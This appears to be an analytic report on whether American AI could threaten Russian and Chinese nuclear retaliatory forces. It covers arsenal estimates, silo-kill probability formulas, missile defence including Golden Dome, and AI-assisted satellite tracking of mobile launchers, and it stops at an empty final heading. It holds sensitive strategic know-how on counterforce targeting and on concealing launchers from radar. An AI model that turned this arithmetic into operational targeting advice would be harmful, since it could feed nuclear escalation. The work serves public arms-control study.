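# Russian and Chinese fears that US artificial intelligence threatens their nuclear retaliatory forces

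## What must survive for a nuclear force to deter

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Between great powers, this works only if a country can still retaliate after an enemy has struck its nuclear weapons first. The United States, Russia and China try to ensure that they can by putting missiles in hardened silos, on mobile launchers, or in submarines that are hard to find. Many Russian and Chinese analysts fear that American artificial intelligence (AI) could defeat these protections by helping the United States find, destroy, intercept or paralyse their countries' nuclear forces. Some American analysts think a large enough lead in AI might one day make that possible.

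People easily confuse whether a US programme endangers a rival's ability to retaliate with whether the rival believes it does. The first is a question of numbers, physics and engineering. The evidence for the second is what officials and analysts in Moscow and Beijing write and do, including the Chinese studies that the New York Times has reviewed. The answers can differ, so the effects of the belief need separate assessment. A programme that leaves Chinese retaliation intact may still lead Beijing to build more warheads or prepare to fire sooner, and the United States would have to deal with those steps whether or not the fear behind them was sound.

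### Terms

A first strike is a nuclear attack meant to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy can use them. An example would be an American attack on every Russian missile silo while the missiles were still inside. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive, such as a submarine that was on patrol when the attack destroyed its base. Survivability is the likelihood that enough weapons, and the means to order their use, remain after the attack.

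Counterforce means targeting an enemy's weapons and command systems, such as missile silos in the Gansu desert, instead of its cities. Damage limitation is the aim of reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do, by destroying them first or intercepting them. A president who is sure that war has come might destroy half the enemy's launchers so that fewer American cities burn, which would limit damage without disarming the enemy. Outside observers find it hard to distinguish a modest attempt at damage limitation from a disarming first strike, because the same accurate missiles and sensors serve both.

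Mutual vulnerability means that each side can devastate the other no matter who strikes first. The United States and Russia are mutually vulnerable because each could lose most of its arsenal and still destroy the other's largest cities. Strategic stability means that no side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. Two countries that kept all their warheads on submarines nobody could find would come close to it. Putting ten warheads on one missile in a silo reduces stability, because an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two warheads, which gives the owner a reason to fire early in a crisis. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the same pressure on decision makers.

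### Four ways to defeat a second strike

The most direct way to disable a nuclear force is to find the weapons and hit them. A silo cannot move and satellites can photograph it, so the survival of the missile inside depends on the silo's concrete, on how many other silos the attacker must destroy, or on launching before the attacker's warheads land. Mobile launchers (large vehicles that carry and fire ballistic missiles) and ballistic-missile submarines depend on the attacker not knowing where they are.

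An attacker can also intercept missiles that survive its first strike. A missile defence that a full arsenal would overwhelm could more easily stop the missiles that remain after such a strike. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russian leaders have long treated American missile defence as a future danger to their retaliation for this reason.

The third way to prevent retaliation is to block the order to fire rather than attack the weapons. Each nuclear power has a nuclear command system, often abbreviated NC3, which consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people it uses to detect an attack and order a launch. In Russia, Kristensen and colleagues write, only three men are thought to hold the briefcases that can authorise nuclear use, and an order from President Vladimir Putin needs the signature of one of the other two. As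 a precaution against a blocked order, Russia also keeps three launchers at Yurya whose missiles carry no warheads and serve as back-up transmitters of launch codes. A Chinese launch takes more steps, because the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's top military body, must raise the alert and release warheads from storage before anyone can fire most of the missiles.

The fourth way combines the other three, and it can succeed where each alone would fail. For example, an attack that destroys 80 per cent of a hypothetical country's 400 warheads leaves 80. If orders reach the crews of three-quarters of those, 60 are launched, and if the defence stops half, 30 reach their targets. The attack alone would have left 80 warheads, the defence alone 200 and the damage to communications alone 300. This calculation assumes that the three failures are independent. They might not be, because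 a blow to the command system that delayed the dispersal of mobile launchers would also increase the share of warheads that the attack destroys.

Whether 30 arriving warheads would deter an attack is a judgement about how much damage the attacker's leaders could bear, and it cannot be calculated. The defender does not need to be certain that this many would arrive. If the attacker's planners expect three warheads to arrive but cannot rule out 30, no sane government would attack while peace remained possible. In a crisis, leaders who believe war is inevitable might judge the same odds differently.

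### The three arsenals

The standard public estimates of nuclear forces come from a small group at the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation in Washington. Its members write both the SIPRI chapter and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* surveys, so neither source independently confirms the other. The figures below follow Kristensen and Korda for January 2026. The split between silos and mobile launchers comes from adding up the entries in two tables by Kristensen and colleagues, *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) and *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The figure of 50 spare American silos comes from the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America*.

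| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads in the military stockpile | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 |
| Deployed warheads | 1,770 | 1,796 | about 34 |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 400 loaded, 50 spare | 126 | 343, many perhaps empty |
| Mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles | none | 198 | 132 |
| Ballistic-missile submarines (missiles they can carry) | 14 (280) | 13 (208) | 6 (72) |
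| Bombers with a nuclear role | 65 | 60 | 20 |

"Deployed" here means on a missile or at a base with operational forces. The United States has most of its deployed warheads on submarines, about 970, compared with 400 on silo-based missiles, which carry one each. About 300 more are at bomber bases, and 100 to 120 bombs are at airfields in Europe. Russia has about 892 deployed warheads on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and 200 at bomber bases. Its silo and submarine missiles are ready to launch within minutes. Both navies usually have about two of their missile submarines in long refits, so not all of them are available.

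China keeps nearly all its warheads away from its missiles, in regional depots and a central store in the Qinling mountains. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that perhaps 34 warheads are on launchers, but they call this number uncertain. China also has about 300 mobile launchers for the DF-26, a regional missile that cannot reach the continental United States, and about a third of those launchers have a nuclear mission.

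The main uncertainty is how many of the 320 silos that China has built since 2020, in three desert fields at Yumen, Hami and Yulin, contain missiles. The US Department of Defense assesses that China has loaded more than 100 of them. SIPRI's press release *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) puts the number at "hundreds", but the institute's own chapter gives the Pentagon's lower figure, which is safer to use. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and saw no widespread loading, though this does not prove that none took place. They can reproduce the Pentagon's count of just over 600 Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to the new silos, so the headline total of 620 is partly an inference from an American claim.

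### Why the question is sharper for Beijing

If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of Russia's roughly 1,596 warheads on deployed missiles, about 160 would survive. The same rate of destruction would leave China with 48 of about 480, assuming it had had time to mount every warhead assigned to its intercontinental and submarine missiles. A missile defence that hardly matters against 160 warheads might matter a good deal against 48, so improvements in American sensors or interceptors would worry Beijing before they worried Moscow. China would be in a worse position in a surprise attack, with a few dozen warheads on launchers and the rest in depots that are themselves targets.

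Kristensen and colleagues think a surprise attack on China is unlikely, and expect a period of tension that would leave time to mount the warheads. They argue that because China's launchers are in tunnels spread across vast mountain areas, not even a large nuclear power could prevent it from retaliating with at least some of its missiles. Their argument leaves open how many missiles would survive, whether they would receive their orders, and whether they would get past a defence. China also now has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States, so the United States would have more launchers to target there than in Russia, even if some silos are empty. But China still has far fewer warheads than either country. If it passes 1,000 by 2030, as the Pentagon expects, SIPRI estimates that it will have about a quarter of the present American or Russian stockpile.

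### The end of New START

The New START treaty, in force from 2011 until February 2026, limited the American and Russian side of this problem by capping each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, it also capped each at 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 800 launchers, deployed or not. China was never a party to the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists notes in *The Aftermath* that its expiry left strategic nuclear weapons without any treaty cap for the first time since 1972.

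New START's verification measures lapsed too. *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?* (Straight Arrow News) lists 18 on-site inspections a year, data exchanges twice a year and notice of launches. In one type of inspection, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, inspectors picked a single missile at short notice and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover but only if the number remained clear. Korda told Arizona Public Radio (2026) that the two sides exchanged more than 25,000 notifications over the treaty's life.

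Much of this had stopped before the treaty lapsed. Putin suspended Russian participation in 2023, and in its last data, from September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads on 540 launchers. Kristensen and colleagues now estimate 1,796 warheads. Part of the difference arises because the treaty counted one warhead per bomber and ignored the weapons stored nearby. But their estimate for missiles alone is slightly above the old limit, and without inspections outsiders have no good way to tell whether Russia has exceeded it or the estimate is a little high.

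In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's central limits for a year after the treaty expired. Washington rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal", but Russia has indicated that it will stay within the limits for now. If it didn't, it could raise its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent, which would take days for bombers, months for submarines and years for land-based missiles. That possibility makes an assessor's starting numbers less reliable and gives planners on both sides another reason to assume the worst about each other.

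### The kinds of AI concerned

Artificial intelligence covers many technologies, including two kinds of software that can help find nuclear weapons. Recognition software learns from examples to pick out patterns in images or signals, such as the outline of a missile vehicle in a satellite radar image or the sound of a pump in an underwater recording. Fusion software combines reports from many sensors, so that a photograph, a radio transmission and a radar detection from different moments form a single track of one vehicle. Fusion can also help with interception, because a defence has to follow warheads and tell them from decoys.

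Planning aids match weapons to targets and propose a schedule faster than a human staff could, which matters most when the targets move. Language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, can translate and summarise reports, draft assessments for commanders and write computer code. Other programs, some of them built on language models, find flaws in software. An intruder could use them to find a way into the networks that carry warnings and orders, and the networks' owner could use them to find what to repair.

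All of these kinds of AI depend on other hardware. Recognition software needs a satellite overhead at the right time, and even a perfect track of a launcher is useless without a weapon that can arrive before the launcher drives off. AI can change fractions in the earlier arithmetic: the share of launchers found, of orders blocked, or of warheads intercepted. Anyone who claims that AI threatens a second strike ought to specify which fraction it would change and by how much.

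Russia and China mainly fear American AI being used against their nuclear forces. AI inside a country's own nuclear command is a related but separate subject. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many such command systems. Although the field is very secretive, they say the general assumption is that AI mainly supports maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not targeting or launch decisions.

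### The order of the judgement

The assessment has to start with how many missiles would survive a given attack and get through a given defence, because this determines how much American sensors would have to improve to change the outcome. The next questions are whether AI could improve them that much against mobile launchers and submarines, whether it could cut or corrupt the command system, and whether the combination could disarm Russia or China. Without those answers, nobody can tell whether Russian and Chinese beliefs are accurate or exaggerated. Those beliefs shape the two countries' responses, which include building more warheads and adopting launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles and before any has exploded. These responses partly determine how dangerous a crisis would be. Remedies come last because they depend on whether the fear is justified.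 Reassurance may calm a mistaken fear but will do little about a well-founded one, which calls for limits on the capability itself.

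## Estimating how many missiles survive an attack and pass the defences

Analysts have used the same short calculation since the Cold War to estimate the results of a first strike. It works best for silos, so the worked example below leaves out mobile launchers and submarines.

### The chance of destroying a silo

A warhead destroys a silo if it explodes close enough. The greatest distance at which it succeeds is the lethal radius, which grows with the power of the explosion and shrinks as the silo gets stronger. Analysts express accuracy as the circular error probable, or CEP: the radius of a circle around the target inside which half of the warheads land. If the misses scatter equally in every direction and follow a bell curve, the chance that one warhead lands within the lethal radius is

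1 − 0.5^((lethal radius ÷ CEP)²)

When the lethal radius equals the CEP, the formula gives a chance of one half of destroying the silo, as the definition of CEP requires. With a lethal radius of 200 metres and a CEP of 100 metres, the ratio is 2, its square is 4, and the chance is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. If the missile launches, flies and detonates properly only 85 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 0.80.

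One such warhead for each of China's 320 new silos would leave about 65 intact. If the attacker sent two to each silo, and the second warhead's success did not depend on the first's, each silo would survive with a probability of 0.203 × 0.203, or about 0.041, and about 13 would remain. That attack would use 640 warheads, nearly half of the roughly 1,370 that the United States has on deployed missiles. A third warhead for each silo would reduce the survivors to about three and raise the total to 960 warheads.

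Thirteen is an average, and luck alone would put most results between 6 and 20. The chance that no silo survives is about one in 700,000. The attack would therefore fail to disarm China, though it might limit the damage from Chinese retaliation. Glaser and Fetter (2016) examine whether the United States should keep and improve its ability to limit damage in a war with China. They note that this choice is central to American nuclear strategy but has had little public attention.

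### Models of whole arsenals

*The End of MAD?* (2006), by the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, is the best-known attempt to extend this arithmetic to a whole arsenal. (MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, an older name for mutual vulnerability.) Lieber and Press modelled a surprise American attack on Russia's long-range nuclear forces. They concluded that the United States was close to "nuclear primacy", meaning that it could conceivably disarm Russia or China with a first strike.

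The journal *International Security* then printed three critical letters and a reply from Lieber and Press, under the title *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues 2007). One of the critics, James Wirtz, pointed out that the modelled attack sent 2,890 weapons against 799 targets. At about 3.6 weapons per target, even the values in the silo example would leave only two or three targets intact. The result therefore depends mostly on the model's assumptions about the day of the attack, and little on the formula. The model assumed that Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers were crowded onto a few runways, its mobile launchers were in their garrisons, and it could not fire before the first warheads landed. It also assumed that the United States had brought its own forces to full readiness without Russia noticing.

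Wirtz argued that these conditions would not hold in a crisis. The attack might be feasible in peacetime, but no president would have a reason to order it then. A crisis might provide a reason, but it would also lead Russia to send a few submarines to sea and move some launchers out of garrison. He added that if the model had given Russia the same advantages, it would have shown Russian primacy instead. An attack on this scale would use up most of the American strategic arsenal, and Wirtz warned that even a strike on China's smaller force could leave the United States open to Russian coercion while it rebuilt its arsenal.

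Tom Sauer objected that one accurate and invulnerable weapon was enough to deter an attack, since he could imagine no American interest worth the certain loss of a major city. Wirtz came close to this view when he wrote that policymakers would fear retaliation with even a couple of weapons more than they would welcome the chance to strike.

Lieber and Press answered that none of the letters disputed their finding that the United States could carry out a disarming strike. This understates Wirtz's objection that the assumptions had decided the outcome before the analysis began. But Lieber and Press had conceded in their original article that an attack on an alerted Russian force would probably fail. Both sides therefore thought success depended on catching Russia unprepared, but they disagreed about how much that possibility mattered.

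Pavel Podvig, a specialist on the Russian arsenal, disputed some of the evidence that Russia's forces were decaying. In *Open to question* (2006), on the website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, he accepted that over 80 per cent of the silo-based missiles might have outlived their original service lives, but pointed out that Russia regularly and successfully tested missiles that had spent 25 years or more in silos. He also noted that Lieber and Press had cited failed submarine launches in 2004 without mentioning the much larger number that succeeded. These objections affect how far the finding applied in 2006, but they matter less now that Russia has replaced most of its Soviet-era missiles.

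Lieber and Press (2017) later widened the argument in *The New Era of Counterforce*, which held that technology was making all arsenals harder to hide and protect, and that the United States should improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its arsenal. In an abstract with the same title, Lieber attributed the change to accurate weapons, which had undercut hardened silos, and remote sensing, which had undercut concealment. Lieber and Press also argued in the journal *Strategic Studies Quarterly* that accurate nuclear strikes could produce almost no fallout. Wirtz also objected that the attack on Russia they envisaged would kill or injure something like 25 million people. If Lieber and Press are right about fallout, one restraint on a first strike is weaker than he supposed, though the risk of retaliation remains.

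The main published model for China is *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020), by a Chinese scholar. Wu tested China's forces against a Soviet attack in 1984 and American attacks in 2000 and 2010, and found Chinese retaliation "far from assured" in all three cases. Because Beijing accepted this for decades, he inferred that it sets a very low standard for what deters. His earlier article, *Certainty of Uncertainty*, calls this standard "first strike uncertainty", meaning that the attacker must never feel confident of destroying everything and the doubt must be large enough to matter. A talk summary from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2019), an American nuclear weapons laboratory, adds his explanation that China put political control of its weapons ahead of their survival, and his forecast that the United States was highly unlikely to push China's deterrent below its 2010 level.

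Wu, like Lieber and Press, found that an American attack might have destroyed nearly all of China's long-range weapons, but drew a different lesson. Wu infers that the chance of a few missiles surviving was enough to deter an attack. The absence of an attack on China between 1984 and 2010 does not prove this, because Moscow and Washington may not have wanted to attack. China's recent conduct also fits poorly with such a low standard for deterrence. A government content with 2010 levels of survival had little need for 320 more silos, unless it expected American improvements to reduce those levels. The last case in Wu's model also predates the silos, so the findings do not automatically apply to the present force.

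### What AI could add against silos

AI would do little to improve an attack on silos. Satellite photographs already show where they are, and the formula's three inputs depend on engineering. The first depends on the strength of the concrete and the power of the warhead, the second on the guidance system, and the third on the condition of the missile. Missiles are already accurate enough that even a large further gain has limited value. Halving the CEP from 100 metres to 50 reduces the number of surviving silos from 13 to about 7, and nearly all of those survive because both of the missiles aimed at them malfunctioned.

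Telling loaded silos from empty ones could matter more. Suppose only 100 of the 320 silos contained missiles and software identified those 100 correctly. The attacker could send four warheads to each, 400 in all, and would probably destroy every missile. But if the software mistook one loaded silo in ten for an empty one, ten missiles would escape attack, more than the four that would survive if the attacker sent two warheads to every silo.

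The software would also need something to observe. Kristensen and Korda report that China displayed a silo-loading vehicle at its September 2025 parade, and satellites might see one at work. But China could also send loaders to empty silos. Even a missile in a silo may lack a warhead, since Kristensen and Korda say only that some might carry warheads during exercises. No satellite photograph would show whether a missile has one.

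AI might also help to reassign warheads during the attack. If planners could detect every malfunction and send a replacement in time, two working warheads would reach each silo, and about one silo would survive instead of 13. This would take roughly 110 extra launches. In practice, planners would learn of last-moment failures too late to act, and replacements would arrive late, when the defender may have fired its remaining missiles. Conventional computers can do much of the reassignment anyway, so AI would contribute less than the drop from 13 to one suggests.

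### Adding missile defence

The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles. If it fires four at each incoming warhead and each interceptor has a 0.5 chance of a hit, a warhead has a 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, chance of getting past all four. The interceptors run out after 11 warheads, so the defence destroys about ten on average.

| Single-warhead missiles launched | Destroyed by the defence | Arriving |
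|---|---|---|
| 13 | about 10 | about 3 |
| 100 | about 10 | about 90 |
| 320 | about 10 | about 310 |

The same interceptors stop three per cent of a full launch from the silos, but more than three-quarters of the missiles that survive a first strike. If every assumption holds, they also raise the chance that no missile from the 320 silos gets through after such a strike from one in 700,000 to a little under one in five. Rivals therefore have most to fear from a first strike combined with missile defence.

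The country that owns the silos has inexpensive ways to get more warheads through. If each of the 13 missiles released three decoys that looked exactly like warheads, the interceptors would face 52 objects and could engage only 11. About ten real warheads would get through instead of three. If each missile instead carried three warheads, about 29 of the 39 would get through.

AI might change the outcome more here than it does against silos. Software that picked out the real warheads would cut the number that get through from ten back to three. It could do this only if the sensors recorded some physical difference between warheads and decoys, such as how they cool or tumble, and the country using the decoys would try to remove that difference. Software could also save interceptors by firing one, checking for a hit and firing again only if it missed, if there was enough time.

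### Golden Dome in late 2026

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a much larger defence, now called Golden Dome. It is meant to protect the whole United States against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, with sensors and weapons on land, at sea, in the air and in orbit. Since the early 2000s, American missile defence policy had focused mainly on limited threats from states such as North Korea and on accidental launches. According to *Golden Dome Missile Shield Passes First Tests, Targets 2028 Launch*, an approving article from the conservative membership organisation AMAC, the Pentagon describes the new system as a defence against near-peer adversaries too.

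Golden Dome's space layer has the most bearing on Russian and Chinese missiles. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors* reports that 12 companies share $3.2 billion to develop prototypes. Some would hit missiles in the boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, while the engines burn and before any decoys separate. The Space Force expects to fly prototypes from 2027, attempt to destroy a missile in flight in 2029, and begin buying successful designs in 2030. Trump promised a fully operational shield before his term ends in January 2029, but on this schedule it would not yet include the orbital interceptors.

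Little has been published about AI in the programme. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson told DefenseScoop, in *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026), that the first large tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons. ("C2" is command and control.) AMAC describes an Army exercise in which radar data travelled about 9,000 miles through SpaceX's Starshield satellites and was precise enough for targeting. These accounts suggest that AI would mainly combine sensor reports and match weapons to targets. A boost-phase interceptor would depend heavily on such automation, because its operators would have only a minute or two to decide.

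In the most publicised test, on 24 June 2026, a directed-energy system autonomously found, targeted and destroyed several drones and cruise missiles, according to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Even if his account is accurate, the test does not show that the system could intercept an intercontinental missile, which travels many times faster and spends most of its flight in space. OKDiario's *The U.S. just ran the first test of its Golden Dome shield* (2026) notes that the Pentagon did not immediately disclose the location, the exact weapon or the number of targets. NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026) states that Hegseth has moved to limit the office that independently tests American weapons, and that the Pentagon reportedly plans only a demonstration under ideal conditions by the end of 2028.

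Cost estimates differ widely because they are for different systems. NDTV Profit gives the White House figure as $185 billion and the highest independent estimate as $3.6 trillion. The Congressional Budget Office could not estimate the cost of the actual design because the Pentagon had released too little about it, so it estimated the cost of a hypothetical system that fitted Trump's order, at $1.2 trillion over 20 years. According to OKDiario, that system would have 7,800 satellites in low orbit, each lasting about five years, so the United States would have to build about 30,000 over 20 years.

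Congress has so far provided $24.4 billion through a 2025 budget law and another $13 billion for 2026. Aerospace America reported in *Golden Dome funding is 90% obligated, Guetlein says* (2026) that the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, had committed 90 per cent of the funding by August. He warned in Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Faces Budget Uncertainty Amid Growth* (2026) that the effort would probably end if Congress refused more money.

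The main technical objection to the shield is that a large attack could overwhelm it. The CBO's hypothetical system would fully repel an attack by a regional power such as North Korea, but the office cautioned that a mass Russian or Chinese launch might get through, the Romanian newspaper Gândul reported in *Pentagonul a finalizat cu succes primul test al sistemului „Golden Dome”*. Part of the difficulty is that satellites in low orbit circle the Earth continually, so at any moment nearly all of them are too far from a given launch site to reach a missile while its engines burn. If one in 500 were close enough, a figure chosen only for illustration, 7,800 satellites with one interceptor each would provide about 16 shots. If each shot had an even chance of hitting, they would destroy about eight missiles. Losing eight would matter little to a force of 320 missiles, but it would be more than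 half of the 13 that a first strike might leave.

### Common errors in these estimates

The most common mistake is to treat guessed inputs as facts. Nobody outside China has measured how strong the new silos are, and even the United States is uncertain how accurate and reliable its missiles would be in a real war. The table shows how many of the 320 silos would survive an attack by two warheads each under different guesses.

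| Lethal radius | CEP | Reliability | Silos surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 100 m | 0.85 | 13 |
| 200 m | 100 m | 0.75 | 28 |
| 150 m | 100 m | 0.85 | 35 |
| 200 m | 200 m | 0.85 | 106 |
| 150 m | 150 m | 0.75 | 125 |
| 250 m | 75 m | 0.95 | 1 |

A published estimate is of little use without its inputs. In ABS-CBN's *China now has the nuclear strength to hit back*, a former Chinese colonel cites American assessments that only one Chinese warhead would survive a first strike and reach the United States. He does not name the assessments, so readers cannot tell what year, alert level or defences the estimate is based on.

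Analysts also tend to multiply probabilities as though each failure were independent. A shared design fault could disable every attacking missile of one type, and debris from the first explosion at a silo could destroy the second incoming warhead. Either would leave more of the targeted missiles intact than the formula predicts. Interceptors can also fail together. If one misses because it mistook a decoy for a warhead, the other three will probably make the same mistake.

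An estimate overstates the retaliating country's arsenal if it counts weapons the country could deploy as weapons it has deployed. Schneider (2024), in the *Journal of Policy & Strategy*, cites the Pentagon's 2023 count of at least 300 completed Chinese silos and argues that China's missiles are powerful enough to carry two to three times as many warheads as the Pentagon projected for 2035. Both points may be correct, but some completed silos may be empty and some missiles may carry fewer warheads than they can lift. An assessor who assumes full silos and full loads will overstate what China could fire back today, and may wrongly conclude that its ability to retaliate is already secure.

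## Whether AI can find mobile launchers and submarines

The formula for silos depends on the attacker knowing where to aim. The attacker would have to find mobile launchers and submarines at sea before attacking them. AI could help far more with that search than with an attack on silos, because much of the work is looking through large amounts of data for a few faint signs.

Mobile launchers and submarines are easiest to find in peacetime. Most countries have only a fraction of their missile submarines on patrol. The blogger pimpale thinks AI could make a disarming strike feasible in the 2030s. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale points out that Russia and China normally keep their launchers in garrison, and concludes that tracking them matters only if the defender has been alerted and has sent them out. But in a crisis, some launchers would probably be out already, as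 Wirtz objected to Lieber and Press.

### From sighting a launcher to hitting it

To destroy a launcher that has left its garrison, American forces would have to get a sensor within view of it, recognise it, track it, send its position to a weapon, and hit it. If each of these five steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the attack would destroy about 59 per cent of the launchers. Making one step perfect would raise that only to about 66 per cent, because each of the other four would still fail one time in ten.

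Satellites provide most of the views, since aircraft would have to survive Russian or Chinese air defences. Optical satellites can show details smaller than a metre, but they need daylight and a clear sky. Infrared sensors work at night, but heavy cloud blocks them too. Radar works at night and through cloud. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007), a study by a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes the two ways a satellite can use radar. In imaging mode, the radar combines echoes from many points along its orbit into a picture, which works best for stationary objects. In moving-target mode, it picks out vehicles because their motion towards or away from the satellite slightly changes the frequency of the echo. A launcher disappears from the moving-target display when it parks, so operators have to switch to imaging mode to check whether a missing launcher has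 stopped.

Operators can use intercepted radio signals to decide where to point these sensors. A crew that transmits reveals roughly where it is, and a burst of messages from a garrison may mean launchers are about to leave. An intercept rarely gives a position precise enough to aim a weapon, but it can narrow the search from a province to a valley.

Recognition software then has to pick out the launcher from everything else in the images. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepts than its analysts can examine. It also probably has many pictures of launchers to train software on, because China parades them through Beijing. If he is right, software would remove a bottleneck without any new satellites.

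Keeping track of the launcher is harder. A radar satellite 1,000 kilometres up can watch one spot for about 13 minutes before the next satellite must take over. Li describes an American plan from the late 1990s to predict the launcher's movements during gaps in coverage. A computer would assume that the launcher stayed on the road at its last known speed and, at each junction, would start a new predicted track along every exit. If every junction had three exits, five junctions without a fresh sighting would produce 243 possible positions. AI could rank these by how launchers have behaved in past exercises, but identifying the correct one would still require another sighting.

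### How quickly a sighting goes out of date

A launcher that can drive in any direction at speed v could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(vt)² after a delay of t. At 40 km/h, that area is about 140 square kilometres after 10 minutes and about 5,000 after an hour. Halving the delay cuts the area to a quarter.

Launchers on ordinary roads have fewer places to go. Li used the average density of Chinese roads, 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre, to calculate how many nuclear warheads the United States would need to cover every stretch of road a launcher could have reached. He assumed that a submarine-launched missile would take 14 minutes to arrive, and that a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy any launcher within 2.875 kilometres. If the Americans knew the launcher's position at the moment they fired, they would need this many warheads for it:

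| Speed of the launcher | Average road density | Very dense roads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 2 | 4 |
| 40 km/h | 8 | 16 |
| 90 km/h | 40 | 80 |

The number of warheads needed rises quickly with any delay before firing. At 40 km/h and average road density, Li's method gives about 15 warheads if the last sighting was five minutes old when the missile left, and about 150 if it was 46 minutes old. Software that recognised a launcher in seconds and sent its position straight to the weapon could therefore greatly reduce the number of warheads the attacker needs. A missile that could change its aim in flight would reduce it further, but it would need a sensor watching the launcher and a link to the missile until the end of the flight. A conventional warhead would need this kind of tracking anyway, because it has to land very close to the launcher.

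Li assumed that China would have about 20 such launchers, while the United States had roughly 3,000 warheads on its missiles. He concluded that the launchers would probably all be destroyed if the Americans could locate them. Both numbers have since changed in China's favour. China now has 132 launchers, and the United States has roughly 1,370 warheads on deployed missiles. Using eight warheads per launcher would take 1,056 of them, leaving about 310 for China's 343 silos. But launchers in remote mountains have fewer roads available than the average suggests, and destroying slower launchers would take far fewer warheads. At 20 km/h, two warheads per launcher would be enough, or 264 in total.

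### False alarms

Launchers are rare among large vehicles, so even very good recognition software would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 launchers are moving among a million large vehicles. A detector that flags 99 per cent of launchers and one per cent of other vehicles would raise 99 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones, for lorries, buses and cranes. Only about one per cent of its alarms would be correct. If it flagged only 0.01 per cent of other vehicles, it would raise about 100 false alarms, and about half of its alarms would be correct.

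Combining sources can achieve the same improvement with a poorer detector. Two independent looks, each with a one per cent rate of false positives, would both wrongly flag the same vehicle about 0.01 per cent of the time. If intercepts and knowledge of the garrisons ruled out all but 10,000 of the million vehicles, a single look would also be right about half the time it flagged a launcher. This is the best argument for fusion software, but it depends on errors in one source being independent of errors in the others. A timber lorry with the length and weight of a launcher might cause a false positive in both looks, and decoys would be designed to cause them.

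The attacker also has to decide what to do about detections that may be false. Firing at all of them wastes warheads, and ignoring them lets real launchers escape. An army hunting conventional missiles can send a drone for a closer look and try again the next day. Planners of a nuclear first strike would have to resolve every uncertain detection at nearly the same time, because any launchers they missed could fire back.

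### What radar satellites would miss

Li tested a proposed American system of 21 radar satellites against a launcher trying to avoid them. If the launcher drives three metres from a row of three-storey buildings, the buildings hide it from any satellite on that side that is less than 51 degrees above the horizon. Above 70 degrees, echoes from the ground overwhelm the radar. The satellite could therefore see the launcher at fewer than a quarter of the angles it passes through. Trees along both sides of a road would hide the launcher almost completely.

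A radar satellite can also lose track of a launcher when the road bends. When a launcher drives across the radar's line of sight, its distance from the satellite barely changes and its echo looks like that of the ground. Li calculated that a launcher travelling at 20 km/h on a straight road would vanish for 36 to 100 seconds, long enough to move 200 to 560 metres. If it vanished while turning at a busy junction, the radar could not distinguish it from the other vehicles that reappeared.

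China could also put a flat-sided cover over the launcher to reflect radar waves away from the satellite. In theory, this could reduce the launcher's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar, from 10 square metres to 0.01. The United States would then need more than 2,100 satellites instead of 21 to keep the same coverage. If the cover reduced the cross-section only to 0.2 square metres, the United States would still need 200 satellites, which Li thought too expensive. He concluded that the system could not follow Chinese launchers continuously if China took simple precautions.

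His argument about cost is weaker today. The Congressional Budget Office's hypothetical version of Golden Dome has 7,800 satellites, so a constellation of several hundred no longer looks unrealistic. More satellites would also look from more angles. If each had an independent 24 per cent chance of seeing the launcher beside the buildings, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 11 saw it. The trees, however, would block the view of all 11 at once.

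The United States has struggled to build such a system. Congress ended the first programme, Discoverer II, in 2000 because of doubts about its cost and schedule, and the Pentagon cancelled the successor that Li studied in 2008. The Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, have since resumed the work, partly to replace radar aircraft that the Air Force retired in 2023. The United States keeps secret how many of their satellites can track moving vehicles, how often these pass over a given road, and how slow a vehicle they can detect. The hardware has become more affordable since Li wrote, but outsiders cannot tell how much of China or Russia the United States can watch at any moment.

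### The record of past searches

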